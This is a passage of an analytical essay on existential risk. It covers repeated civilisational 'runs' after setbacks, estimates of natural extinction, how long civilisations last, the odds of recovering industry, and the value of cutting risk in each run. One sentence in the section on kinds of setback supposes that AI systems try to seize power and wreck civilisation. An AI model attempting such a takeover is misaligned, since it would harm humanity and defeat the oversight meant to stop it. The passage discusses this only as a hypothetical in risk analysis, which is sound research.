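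AI systems provide a case with enough data to check. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. He offered this as a baseline, since departures from it might show what the systems were doing wrong or right. He later reported Gus Hamilton's finding that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so the systems do better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies, and worse on short ones. A mixture of easier and harder tasks of the same length could explain this, since an attempt that has gone well for hours is probably at one of the easier ones. But the systems might also make fewer mistakes once they are well into a task. Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by studying many attempts at many tasks, which is impossible with one civilisation.

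### A different coin, or a warning

Surviving once is also reassuring only if the next run depends on the same underlying fact. Survivors of a setback might build AI differently, with different hardware, and whether that kind of AI can be aligned would be a new question. In the all-or-nothing case, if there were an even chance that the rerun depended on a new and unrelated fact with the same odds, the rerun risk would be 5% instead of zero.

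The setback is also evidence about the next run, and it may raise the expected risk. Suppose that civilisations are either careful or careless, and that ours is equally likely to be either. A careful one has a 5% chance of existential catastrophe in each run and, if it avoids that, a 2% chance of a setback. For a careless one, the figures are 15% and 18%. The expected risk of catastrophe in the first run is therefore 10%. Surviving that run would lower the expected risk for the next one to 9.7%, but surviving it and then suffering a setback would raise it to 13.9%, because most setbacks happen to careless civilisations. This assumes that the survivors remain as careless as before. If the carelessness came from institutions that the setback destroyed, the higher estimate wouldn't apply to them.

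What survival shows also depends on the kind of setback. If AI systems tried to seize power and wrecked civilisation before people stopped them, the survivors would have no reason to think that alignment was easy, because they would have survived without solving it. But surviving a nuclear war would show that such a war need not kill everybody.

### Survivors can only observe survival

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, whether the risk was 1% or 99%, because nobody ever observes their own extinction. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the evidence is visible only to people in a position to see it. Because of this effect, it may seem that survival can't be evidence of anything.

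The main reply is that survival was still more likely if the risk was low. Suppose 1,000 patients have an operation that kills 1% of them, another 1,000 have one that kills 19%, and nobody knows which operation they had. No patient can observe their own death, but 990 people wake up from the first operation and 810 from the second. A patient who wakes should therefore think there is a 55% chance they had the safer one, up from 50% beforehand.

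People alive today can calculate the probability that humanity will survive one run and fail in the next, so the calculation doesn't depend on a survivor reasoning from their own survival. If the risk per run is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and we assume for simplicity that a second run is certain to follow, the probability is the average of 0.99 × 0.01 and 0.81 × 0.19, which is 8.2%. Treating the risk as a known 10% would give 9%. The lower figure comes from averaging over our present uncertainty about the risk, so selection effects don't change it.

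Selection effects are a more serious problem for evidence from the distant past. titotal argues that we can't be living in a world where asteroids are a great danger, because humans would never have had time to evolve in it. But even if most planets were that dangerous, the few lucky enough to produce intelligent life would all have quiet histories. The hospital reply is harder to apply here, because the patients existed before their operations, while humans did not exist when asteroids could have prevented their evolution. Philosophers disagree about whether our existence alone is evidence for a safer world. Estimates of asteroid risk don't depend on the answer, since astronomers can track asteroids and count the craters on the Moon, which would be there whether or not we had survived.

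Nuclear war is an easier case. People were already alive in 1945 to wonder what would happen, and most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. The absence of a nuclear war since then is therefore fairly good evidence about how often such wars happen, but almost no evidence about whether the worst of them would kill everyone.

### Which dangers are like which coin?

MacAskill thinks surviving engineered pandemics looks more like a matter of chance than solving alignment does. If he is right, the objection weakens the case for worrying about a second AI transition but leaves a second encounter with engineered pathogens about as dangerous as the first. That would make preventing pandemics relatively more important than it would otherwise seem.

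The risks from pathogens and AI both depend partly on conditions that could change between runs and partly on facts that would stay the same. Whether anybody releases a deadly pathogen depends on who has the skill and motive, and on how quickly others respond, all of which could differ in another run. Whether a pathogen could kill every human, or whether defences can keep up with attackers, depends more on facts about biology that a setback wouldn't change. With AI, the difficulty of the technical problem may be fixed, but the number of competitors, their caution and the quality of their governments would vary, so humanity might succeed the first time only because a careful company happened to be ahead.

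The difference between chance and ignorance is clearest for nuclear war. Whether a war happens is a matter of chance, but its effect on the climate is a fixed fact that we don't know. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and there is a 20% chance that the cold after any such war would kill everybody. The risk in the first run is then 10%. If humanity survives because no war happens, it learns nothing about the climate, and the risk in a rerun is still 10%. If it survives a war, it learns that people can live through one, and the risk falls to zero. Somebody who knew that humanity had survived, but not whether there had been a war, should put the rerun risk at 5.6%.

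## Where the input numbers come from

How much surviving once should change an estimate of risk depends on the evidence behind that estimate. Estimates of natural extinction risk are based on a very long record. For the other inputs, people have had only ancient empires, a single industrial revolution and their own judgement to draw on.

### Natural extinction

A species that has lasted a long time probably doesn't have a high chance of dying out each year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones, assuming the risk is the same every year. Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million,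 so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, which gives a tighter limit that they hold with modest confidence.

The ceilings fall if the record starts earlier. The table converts them to risks per century.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Ceiling, modest confidence | Ceiling, near certainty |
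|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| Modern humans (older Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The long record could be misleading if only a species with a long history can study its own past. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a step, such as the origin of language or writing, that humans must pass before they can do science. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, however slow, the highest ceiling in the table rises only from 0.69% to 0.83%. The rise is small because, if the extinction rate were high, very few species would survive to do science, and nearly all of those would have got there quickly and so have a shorter record than ours.

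Humanity's survival record loses its value as evidence about extinction risk only if science always takes about the same time to develop. If it takes exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million), so anyone who accepts a risk that high must also think that science was even less likely to start early. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe, which suggests that the time science takes to develop is not fixed.

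Extinction rates of other species provide a check that depends less on our own survival. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.02% per century. Corrected for gaps in the fossil record, the typical lifespan of early human species was around 970,000 years, which implies a rate of about 0.01% per century. Both rates are well below the upper bounds for modern humans.

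Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the arithmetic, which he doesn't dispute, has little bearing on modern civilisation. Our ancestors had no power grids to lose in a solar storm and no aircraft to spread a new disease. They also had no civilisation that could collapse until about 10,000 years ago.

Baum uses a rough formula for events that have never happened: if something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly chance is about 1/(3n). For human extinction over 200,000 years, this gives about 1 in 600,000 a year. The formula leaves the chance of collapse very uncertain because it doesn't determine when to start counting. If we count from the start of global industrial civilisation, taken as 200 years ago, the chance is 1 in 600 a year, or about 15% per century. If we count all 10,000 years of civilisation, it is about 0.3% per century, nearly fifty times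 lower.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse, as when a government mistakes a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliates. They reply that the increase would have to be large. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone, modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk by at least 14, so most of the danger would be human-made anyway. This is a good reply about extinction, but Baum seems to be right that the long record is almost no help with collapse.

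The record is more useful for people living after a collapse, because they would live much as our ancestors did. Over a dark age of 10,000 years, the modest-confidence ceilings imply that the chance of natural extinction is at most 11% based on the record of modern humans, or about 1% based on the record of the whole genus. Arepo's early inputs included a 15% chance that a preindustrial society would go extinct before it industrialised again. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk from natural hazards would take about 14,000 years to reach 15%. Part of Arepo's 15% presumably covers permanent stagnation, which the model counts as extinction.

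### How long do civilisations last?

In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper treats 87 ancient civilisations as though they had all begun on the same day, and counts how many were left after each interval. The data come from Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, and cover 3000 BCE to 1000 CE. The shortest-lived civilisation lasted 14 years and the longest 1,150.

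The number of surviving civilisations falls roughly exponentially, by about 0.35% a year. Harper concludes that a civilisation's risk of ending doesn't change with age. At that rate, half would end within 198 years, not the 82 years Harper gives. He adds that Anders Sandberg reached the same conclusion in 2023, though in Sandberg's account a civilisation may still face growing danger because it changes the surroundings it depends on.

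Harper's curve starts at 107 civilisations, although there were only 87, and takes 58 years to fall to that number. This suggests that fewer civilisations ended in their early decades than a constant hazard would predict.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that pattern in a larger dataset of hundreds of premodern states. According to Resilience, Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires had found no ageing, but in both databases Scheffer's team used, the risk of a state ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed high.

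The models' results depend on whether the hazard is constant or changes with a civilisation's age. With a constant hazard of 0.35% a year, every civilisation has about a 30% chance of ending in the next century, whatever its age. If the hazard instead climbs steadily from zero to 0.5% a year over two centuries and then levels off, the chance of ending is 12% in the first century, 31% in the second and 39% in each later century. A civilisation that had just recovered from a collapse would then be fairly safe at first. Estimating our own risk would also require knowing our civilisation's age, which is unclear. If the present global order began in 1945, its risk is still rising, but if it began with the industrial revolution, the risk has already levelled off.

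Scheffer found that the average hazard rose with age. Differences in frailty between states would by themselves make it fall, because the frailest end first, so individual states probably age at least as fast as the pooled data suggest. But the database may miss states that lasted only a few years and left no trace, which would make young states look safer than they were.

Neither result transfers easily to a global collapse, because the end of a state is often just a change of ruler. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the history of the Old World and finds that about 30% of states collapse from within, in crises that occur when the elite outgrows the positions available to it. Growing neighbours annex the rest. A global civilisation has no neighbours, so it cannot end in this more common way. But in the same simulation, all of the largest empires eventually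 collapse from within, because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them first.

If we ignored all this and used Harper's 0.35% as the annual chance of a setback, the chance of one in the fifty years after advanced AI would be 16%. Counting only the 30% of states that collapse from within lowers it to 5%. MacAskill's illustrative 10% lies between these figures, but they don't support it, because the fall of a state rarely sets its people's technology back a hundred years.

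How closely regions depend on one another matters even more. Suppose ten regions each last 286 years on average, as Harper's rate implies, and then spend a century in ruins. If they are independent, all ten are in ruins at once about one-millionth of the time. If the fall of any region always brings down the other nine, the whole world collapses after an average of 29 years of normal life. The modern world must be somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from data on ancient empires. The University of Exeter notes that societies today differ in many ways from the ones Scheffer studied. Scheffer replies that we can't expect to be immune to mechanisms that brought down states for thousands of years. That argument is reason enough to take collapse seriously, but it doesn't provide a value for q.

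### Would a collapse kill everyone?

Rodriguez's *the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* is the most detailed work on this. She considers three hypothetical catastrophes, assumes each has happened, and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. The last row of the table gives her guess at the point where extinction becomes more likely than not.

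| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Worse nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% |

Much of her optimism comes from what she calls the grace period, the time between a year and a decade when food in shops and warehouses would keep some survivors alive while they learned to farm and fish. She also puts the minimum viable population for starting again at only 100 to 1,000 people, and notes that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

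Survivors would be scattered. If eight million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99 to the power 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, and with eight groups of a million, 92%. Rodriguez thinks it implausible that a group of a million people would have a 99% chance of dying out.

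These calculations assume that the groups' fates are independent, which Rodriguez admits makes extinction look less likely than it is. If there were a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a much longer winter than expected, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Her argument therefore works better for local dangers like drought than for a lasting change to the whole planet.

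She also considers cases in which people failed to cope. The Franklin expedition, more than a hundred explorers stranded in the Arctic, died slowly because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Other expeditions died in Australia and Florida, where food was far easier to find. She replies that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves. Even if a catastrophe killed half of humanity and only a tenth of the surviving farmers still had the land and seed they needed, more than 50 million people could keep farming.

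That seems convincing for the milder cases, though the research behind it is limited. For the section on surviving without food, water and power systems in the mildest case, Rodriguez spent five to ten hours with popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews with experts. She presents the work as a first step. She also leaves out later extinction, for instance after centuries of stagnation. The natural record is a better guide to that risk.

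Rodriguez's cases can help to sort dangers by whether they end a run in extinction or in a setback. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Five billion is a little over 60% of humanity, which falls between Rodriguez's first two cases. On her estimates, even the war in the more pessimistic model would almost certainly leave survivors, so most of its long-run harm would depend on what they managed to rebuild.

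### Would survivors rebuild?

MacAskill's figure of well over 95%, for a catastrophe that leaves eight million people alive, is a personal judgement. Baum writes that there is little analysis of how much worse extinction is than collapse. He notes that Bostrom and Ord briefly argue for a full recovery in most cases, while a longer study by Baum and others is less hopeful.

The natural record gives a rough estimate of the chance that survivors would industrialise again. People farmed for about 10,000 years before anyone industrialised. If survivors were no quicker, they would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of industrialising each year. With a 1 in 87,000 chance of natural extinction each year, they would have a 90% chance of industrialising first. With a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction, this rises to 99%. So recovery is likely even if survivors inherit no useful knowledge, as long as the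 first industrial revolution took about as long as it usually would.

Industry may have arisen unusually early. If the typical wait were a million years, the same two calculations would give only 8% and 47%. We can't rule this out from our own history, because anyone discussing industrial collapse must live in a world where industry arose.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that industrialisation was very unlikely. He borrows the hard-steps model from evolutionary biology, in which the chance of completing k improbable steps by time t is proportional to t to the power k. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64, compared with 2 for a single step. Naudé thinks industrialisation needed at least six steps, including a large population, more skilled and knowledgeable workers, and a demographic transition, in which parents have fewer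 children and educate them better. As evidence, he points out that modern humans had existed for some 300,000 years before the industrial revolution, and that it has happened only once.

Industry could hardly have been invented independently twice, because other countries copied Britain's factories before they had time to develop their own. The six steps Naudé describes also seem to be linked rather than separate strokes of luck. Naudé takes them from the economist Oded Galor, in whose theory they follow from one another. A larger population produces more ideas, so technology improves faster, and faster change eventually makes education worth paying for. If that is how industry arose, survivors might have to wait for their population to grow back, but they wouldn't need to be lucky six times, and they would keep some of the knowledge. Naudé's paper is speculative throughout, and Naudé ends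 it by suggesting that we might be living in a simulation designed to study late-stage capitalism.

The loss of easily reached fuels is a more serious reason for doubt. Ord and Arepo argued about it in the comments on Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). Ord had considered whether depletion would make it harder for civilisation to re-emerge, and still thought the second time would be "easier and faster". Arepo replied that old blueprints could take survivors only as far as the old civilisation had got, and that many would be useless without the same materials. Computers, for instance, would need a very different design in a world without cheap plastics. A slower recovery would also use up more of other resources, such as phosphate rock.

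Neither offered data on how fast people could industrialise without coal, and it is hard to see where such data would come from. The published guesses are still fairly close together: Denkenberger's inputs imply a 79% chance of industrialising again, Arepo's imply 86 to 88%, and Ord has used 90%. "Well over 95%" could be right but seems too confident, because people have industrialised only once, with fuels that are now partly gone.

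### Existential risk in the present run

MacAskill's 17% comes from Ord's 2020 estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Ord also assumed that people will respond to growing dangers with substantial efforts to reduce them. His estimates would have been much higher if he had assumed business as usual.

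Larger groups have since given estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events, to try to persuade one another. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

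Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, with medians of 20% for specialists and 9% for superforecasters. The two groups thought such a catastrophe about three and nine times as likely as extinction, respectively. These estimates are relevant to setbacks, though a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without setting technology back at all.

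ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. A difference of nearly fourteen points from wording alone suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. They also answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 and might well answer differently now. People who build AI systems have no proven skill at forecasting their effects on the world, and superforecasters have no track record on questions that take decades to resolve.

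For engineered pathogens, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's view that full extinction is extremely unlikely. These views may differ partly because an existential catastrophe need not kill everybody.

Disagreement about nuclear war is greater still. Replying to Ord beneath Todd's post, Vasco Grilo compared Ord's estimate of the yearly chance that nuclear war would directly cause human extinction with his own. Ord's figure worked out at about 1 in 200,000, which was 843,000 times Grilo's. For volcanoes, the ratio was nearly 15 million. Both are careful people with access to the same few facts, so most of the difference must come from their choice of method.

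There is better evidence on the chance of a nuclear war than on whether one would kill everybody, because governments have recorded close calls. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses them to model the survival of civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert, and finds a hazard of roughly 0.1% to 1% a year, or 5% to 39% over fifty years. The estimate applies to rival states that are ready to launch on warning and have early, unreliable detection systems. The danger appears to have fallen substantially since the Cold War, but too little time has passed to say by how much.

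Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how a small chance of extinction can follow from a large chance of war. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, a figure they offer only as an illustration, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their highest ceiling for natural causes. The other 999 wars would be lesser disasters, the setbacks that matter for repeated runs.

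### What Ord's estimates include

MacAskill's sixfold increase in the existential risk from nuclear war depends on reading Ord's 0.1% as mainly covering outcomes close to extinction, which is also how Arepo read it. But the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* explains that Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as the death of the whole population.

In a May 2024 comment beneath Todd's post, Ord explained how he had applied the definition. The comment appears under his name and discusses a page of his own book, so there is little doubt that he wrote it. For many risks, he had assumed that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that civilisation had a 90% chance of recovering. This made unrecovered collapse about as likely as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubled his estimates. His examples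 were nuclear war and supervolcanoes. He didn't mention engineered pandemics, so the same breakdown may not apply to them.

For nuclear war, this splits the 0.1% into 0.05% for direct extinction and 0.05% for collapse without recovery. The implied chance of any nuclear collapse is 0.5%, which includes a 0.45% chance of collapse followed by recovery.

MacAskill was therefore mistaken about what the estimate covers, but his sum doesn't clearly count any harm twice. Ord included the collapses that people never recover from, and MacAskill added the danger of a rerun after the ones they do recover from. Harm would be counted twice only if somebody added permanent collapse to Ord's figure, or if Ord used "recovery" to mean reaching a good future, in which case his 10% of failures would already include failed reruns. The comment doesn't make clear which he meant, but in the same exchange he discusses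 recovery as civilisation re-emerging, which favours the narrower meaning.

The larger problem is that MacAskill and Ord assume very different chances of collapse. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance of a nuclear setback after advanced AI arrives. That is ten times the chance Ord's comment implies for a nuclear collapse at any time in the century. With Ord's numbers and a rerun risk of 10%, the rerun adds 0.45% × 0.1, or 0.045 percentage points. This raises the total risk from nuclear war from 0.1% to about 0.15%, an increase of 45% instead of 500%. Even that estimate is too high, because some of Ord's collapses would come before advanced AI and so wouldn't force a rerun.

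Some of the gap comes from definitions, since losing a hundred years of technology is less severe than the collapse of civilisation and should be more likely. The model based on close calls also lends some support to MacAskill's 5%, which is at the bottom of its range for fifty years. But that model describes states on Cold War alert, and the 5% is still an illustrative assumption. Anyone who combines the 5% with Ord's 0.1% is using two incompatible views of how dangerous nuclear war is.

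Ord also said he had left out how these dangers act as risk factors, which raise existential risk from other sources. For example, being on the brink of nuclear war might lead countries to build AI recklessly, even if the war never came. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he thinks war between great powers effectively adds more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. That is more than ten times his figure for nuclear war itself, and more than the half a percentage point that MacAskill's rerun adds.

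### Ranking the inputs

The table runs from the input that evidence constrains best to the one it constrains least.

| Input | Main evidence | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, per century | Survival of humans and related species | At most 0.01% to 0.7% |
| Extinction soon after a collapse | Rodriguez's case studies | Low unless fewer than about 100,000 people survive |
| Recovery of industry | One industrial revolution | 79% to well over 95% |
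| First-run risk | Surveys, a tournament, personal judgement | 1% to 17%, with many people outside this range |
| Setback probability | Ancient states, nuclear close calls | Below 1% to about 40% |
| Rerun risk | None that is direct | No meaningful limits |

Only the number in the top row comes from a long record of what it measures. Extinction after a collapse ranks second because there is a strong argument that nearly everybody would have to die before the survivors were in danger of dying out, unless there were also a severe and lasting global change. Recovery ranks above first-run risk mainly because the guesses about it are closer together. That agreement is weak evidence, because the few people who made the guesses have read one another's work.

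The setback probability ranks so low partly because researchers have hardly studied it. Historians have records of collapses, and engineers could study how far a failure in one region's power, food or chip supply would spread to others. Such work could narrow the range considerably. Research can't do the same for rerun risk, which is subject to all the uncertainty about the first run and also depends on how much the survivors know, what fuels they have left, and how they govern themselves several centuries from now.

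## What reducing risk is worth when setbacks are allowed

Even with poor estimates, someone deciding what to work on can ask which kind of risk it would do most good to lower. In MacAskill's model, each run has a chance p of existential catastrophe and, if it avoids catastrophe, a chance q of ending in a setback. The chance of eventual failure is E = p/D, where D = 1 − (1 − p)q. Lowering p by one percentage point lowers E by about (1 − q)/D² points, while lowering q by one point lowers E by about p(1 − p)/D² points. MacAskill divides the first by the second and finds that a point off p is worth (1 − q)/(p(1 − p)) times as much as a point off q.

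If p and q are both 10%, cutting p by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as cutting q by one point. The two cuts are worth the same if p is 50% and q is 75%, or if p is 20% and q is 84%. Since p(1 − p) can't exceed 25%, cutting p is worth more whenever q is below 75%, whatever p is. This is because p affects every run, while q only adds extra runs, many of which would turn out well.

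MacAskill notes that pessimism makes preventing setbacks relatively more valuable. With q at 10%, raising p from 5% to 50% lowers the ratio from 18.9 to 3.6, because a more dangerous run is worse to repeat. When p is above 50%, the ratio rises again, since few civilisations would survive long enough to have a setback. In Thorstad's models, by contrast, pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk itself.

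Percentage points may be the wrong unit for comparing cuts in risk. One reader of MacAskill's draft thought that deflecting asteroids might remove a fixed amount of risk, while doubling the money for alignment research might remove a fixed proportion. If the same effort would cut either p or q by the same small proportion, the value of cutting p relative to cutting q becomes (1 − q)/(q(1 − p)). With p at 20%, cutting q by a hundredth of its value is as good as doing the same to p once q reaches 56%, compared with 84% when the cuts are equal in percentage points. If q is 10%, the cut in p is about eleven times as good.

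### Reductions that last and reductions that don't

MacAskill's calculation changes p or q in every run. But somebody who makes AI safer this decade may do nothing for people who rebuild civilisation centuries from now. If the change applies only to the present run, lowering p by one percentage point reduces the probability of eventual failure by (1 − q)/D points. This is less than one point because some of the civilisations saved will later suffer a setback and fail anyway. If the change applies to every run, the benefit is multiplied by 1/D, the expected number of runs.

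The table shows how many percentage points the chance of eventual failure falls for each point cut from p or q, when p is 20% and the cut is small.

| Setback probability (q) | Off p, this run only | Off p, every run | Off q, this run only | Off q, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (single hurdle) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.39 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
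| 90% | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.57 | 2.04 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 3.70 |

At a setback probability of 50%, a lasting cut in p is worth 1.39 times its value with a single hurdle, while a cut for this run alone is worth 0.83 times that single-hurdle value. The ratio between the value of cutting p and the value of cutting q is the same whether the cuts last or not, because making a cut last multiplies both values by the expected number of runs.

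At q = 99%, even a lasting cut in p achieves little, because nearly every civilisation that avoids catastrophe is set back and faces the same danger again. If p is 50% or more, setbacks make a one-percentage-point cut in p less valuable than it would be if civilisation faced the danger only once, however long the cut lasts.

If q is 100%, surviving one run always leads to another, as in a world with constant risk. A lasting cut in risk is then worth 1/p times as much as a temporary one, or five times as much if p is 20%. This is why the cost of saving a year of life rose fivefold in Thorstad's biosecurity example when the programme lowered risk only in this century.

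Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* studies how long a reduction in risk lasts, which it calls persistence. In its worked example, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is today. By the same method, halving it for the whole century would be worth about 600 years.

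Lasting reductions in risk are hard to achieve. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last only until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Rethink Priorities suggests that few actions reduce risk for more than fifty years, partly because somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually.

A reduction that helps in a rerun has to last much longer than that and survive a collapse. Treaties, inspection agencies and disease-monitoring networks would probably disappear along with the governments that maintained them. Most of what people now do to reduce existential risk therefore belongs in the table's "this run only" columns. The exceptions are things that survivors could find and use, such as written knowledge or unburned coal.

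Danger could also return without a setback. Rethink Priorities considers a series of "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by safer ones. Adding a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk now by about 25%, roughly the loss expected if a quarter of the civilisations that passed the first filter failed at the second. In the table, a rerun with a 10% chance of happening lowers the value of a one-run cut by only 2%.

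### Safety that can be lost

The formula also treats security as permanent. Suppose instead that a civilisation that gets through the time of perils has a 1% chance per century of falling back into it. Each safe period then lasts 100 centuries on average. Catastrophe is now certain eventually, so E is 100% under every policy. We can instead compare policies by the expected number of safe centuries.

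Let W be the expected number of safe centuries from the start of a run, and let s be the chance of surviving each run. A civilisation that survives gets 100 safe centuries on average and then faces the same prospects again, so W = s(100 + W), which gives W = 100s/(1 − s). If s is 80%, W is 400. Raising s to 90% in every run increases W to 900, a gain of 500 safe centuries. Raising it only in the present run increases W to 0.9 × (100 + 400), or 450, a gain of 50.

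Making the safe period last longer may be better still. Halving the chance of falling back in only the first safe period would make that period last 200 centuries on average. W would then be 0.8 × (200 + 400), or 480. This would raise W more than cutting the present run's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%.

These results depend on what happens when safety ends. If half of all breakdowns killed everybody instead of returning civilisation to the time of perils, W would be 133 before any improvement. Raising survival to 90% would increase W to 164 if the improvement lasted and to 150 if it didn't. A lasting improvement would then be worth less than twice as much as a temporary one, instead of ten times as much.

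### When the structure decides the answer

In a 2026 paper, Sepulveda-Jimenez examined how much the choice of model affects the estimated probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. Sepulveda-Jimenez calls the question deliberately ill-posed and answers it with three models: a time-of-perils model, a Markov chain in which several dangers compete, and a model in which the hazard depends on how technology and governance develop. The inputs include Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on the risk of natural extinction and forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

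The median probability of collapse ranged from about 1% to about 49% across the models, a gap wider than the uncertainty within each one. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for risk over such a long period mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions about how the hazard behaves.

Suppose everyone agrees that the risk this century is 10%. If the risk stays at 10%, the chance of a catastrophe within ten centuries is 65%. If it halves every century, the chance is 19%, and if it drops to 0.1% next century and stays there, the chance is 11%. We can't tell which of these is right from a forecast that stops at 2100.

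The tournament forecasts are also about a slightly different event, extinction, while the models are about collapse without recovery. Sepulveda-Jimenez adds a parameter to link the two, but the evidence can't determine its value, and the estimates stay close to their starting values.

Part of the gap may come from comparing different situations, though. The 1% figure is labelled "post-alignment", so it seems to describe a world that has already solved AI alignment. Even people who disagree about the shape of the hazard would expect such a world to be safer than ours.

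The value of a particular cut in risk varies even more. Rethink Priorities calculated the value of the same small reduction in 20 scenarios, combining different paths for risk with different paths for the value of the future. For a given persistence, the largest result is about 100 million times the smallest. These scenarios leave out partial catastrophes, so including setbacks would add another modelling choice.

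MacAskill's result that cutting p by one percentage point is worth more than cutting q by one point is more robust than any of these totals, since it holds for every value of p when q is below 75%. But it assumes that later runs are as dangerous as this one. If later runs were hopeless, a setback would be as bad as extinction, and the two cuts would be worth the same whenever p equalled q.

### Is formal modelling worth the trouble?

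In *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* (2020), MichaelA proposed estimating how likely people are to recover from different kinds of collapse. Michael Wiebe replied that the estimates would depend almost entirely on the assumptions, and that he expected massive margins of error. He thought a toy model could help frame the question, but he didn't think going further was worth it.

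MichaelA conceded that putting numbers into the model might be the most time-consuming step and the least informative. He suggested asking roughly five experts for their estimates, running the model with them, and testing which inputs affected the results most. That would show what the experts really disagreed about, even if it didn't resolve those disagreements.

Arepo later took up much the same idea, and has described the result as "more of a coding project that would enable us to ask the question". Using Arepo's simple calculator, people estimated that a fall to preindustrial life would do between 2% and 96% as much harm as extinction, a range about as wide as Wiebe feared. But the exercise also did what MichaelA hoped, because it showed that much of the disagreement is about how much harder later runs would be.

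Arepo answers objections like Wiebe's by arguing that funders who work only on extinction already rely on such numbers without stating them. Suppose a nuclear war would cut humanity's chance of settling the stars by 51%, and a funder is twice as likely to succeed in preventing a war as in preventing extinction. Trying to prevent the war is then slightly better, because twice 51% is more than the 100% that extinction would cut. Someone who disagrees has to reject either the 51% or the factor of two.

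Stating the numbers doesn't make people better at guessing them, and more data may not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and finds no single best method for producing them, although some methods suit particular purposes better than others.

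Wiebe seems to be right that a detailed model can't produce a trustworthy total. But a simple model can still show how large an input must be to change a decision, which is one way to test MacAskill's practical conclusions.

### Which dangers deserve more attention

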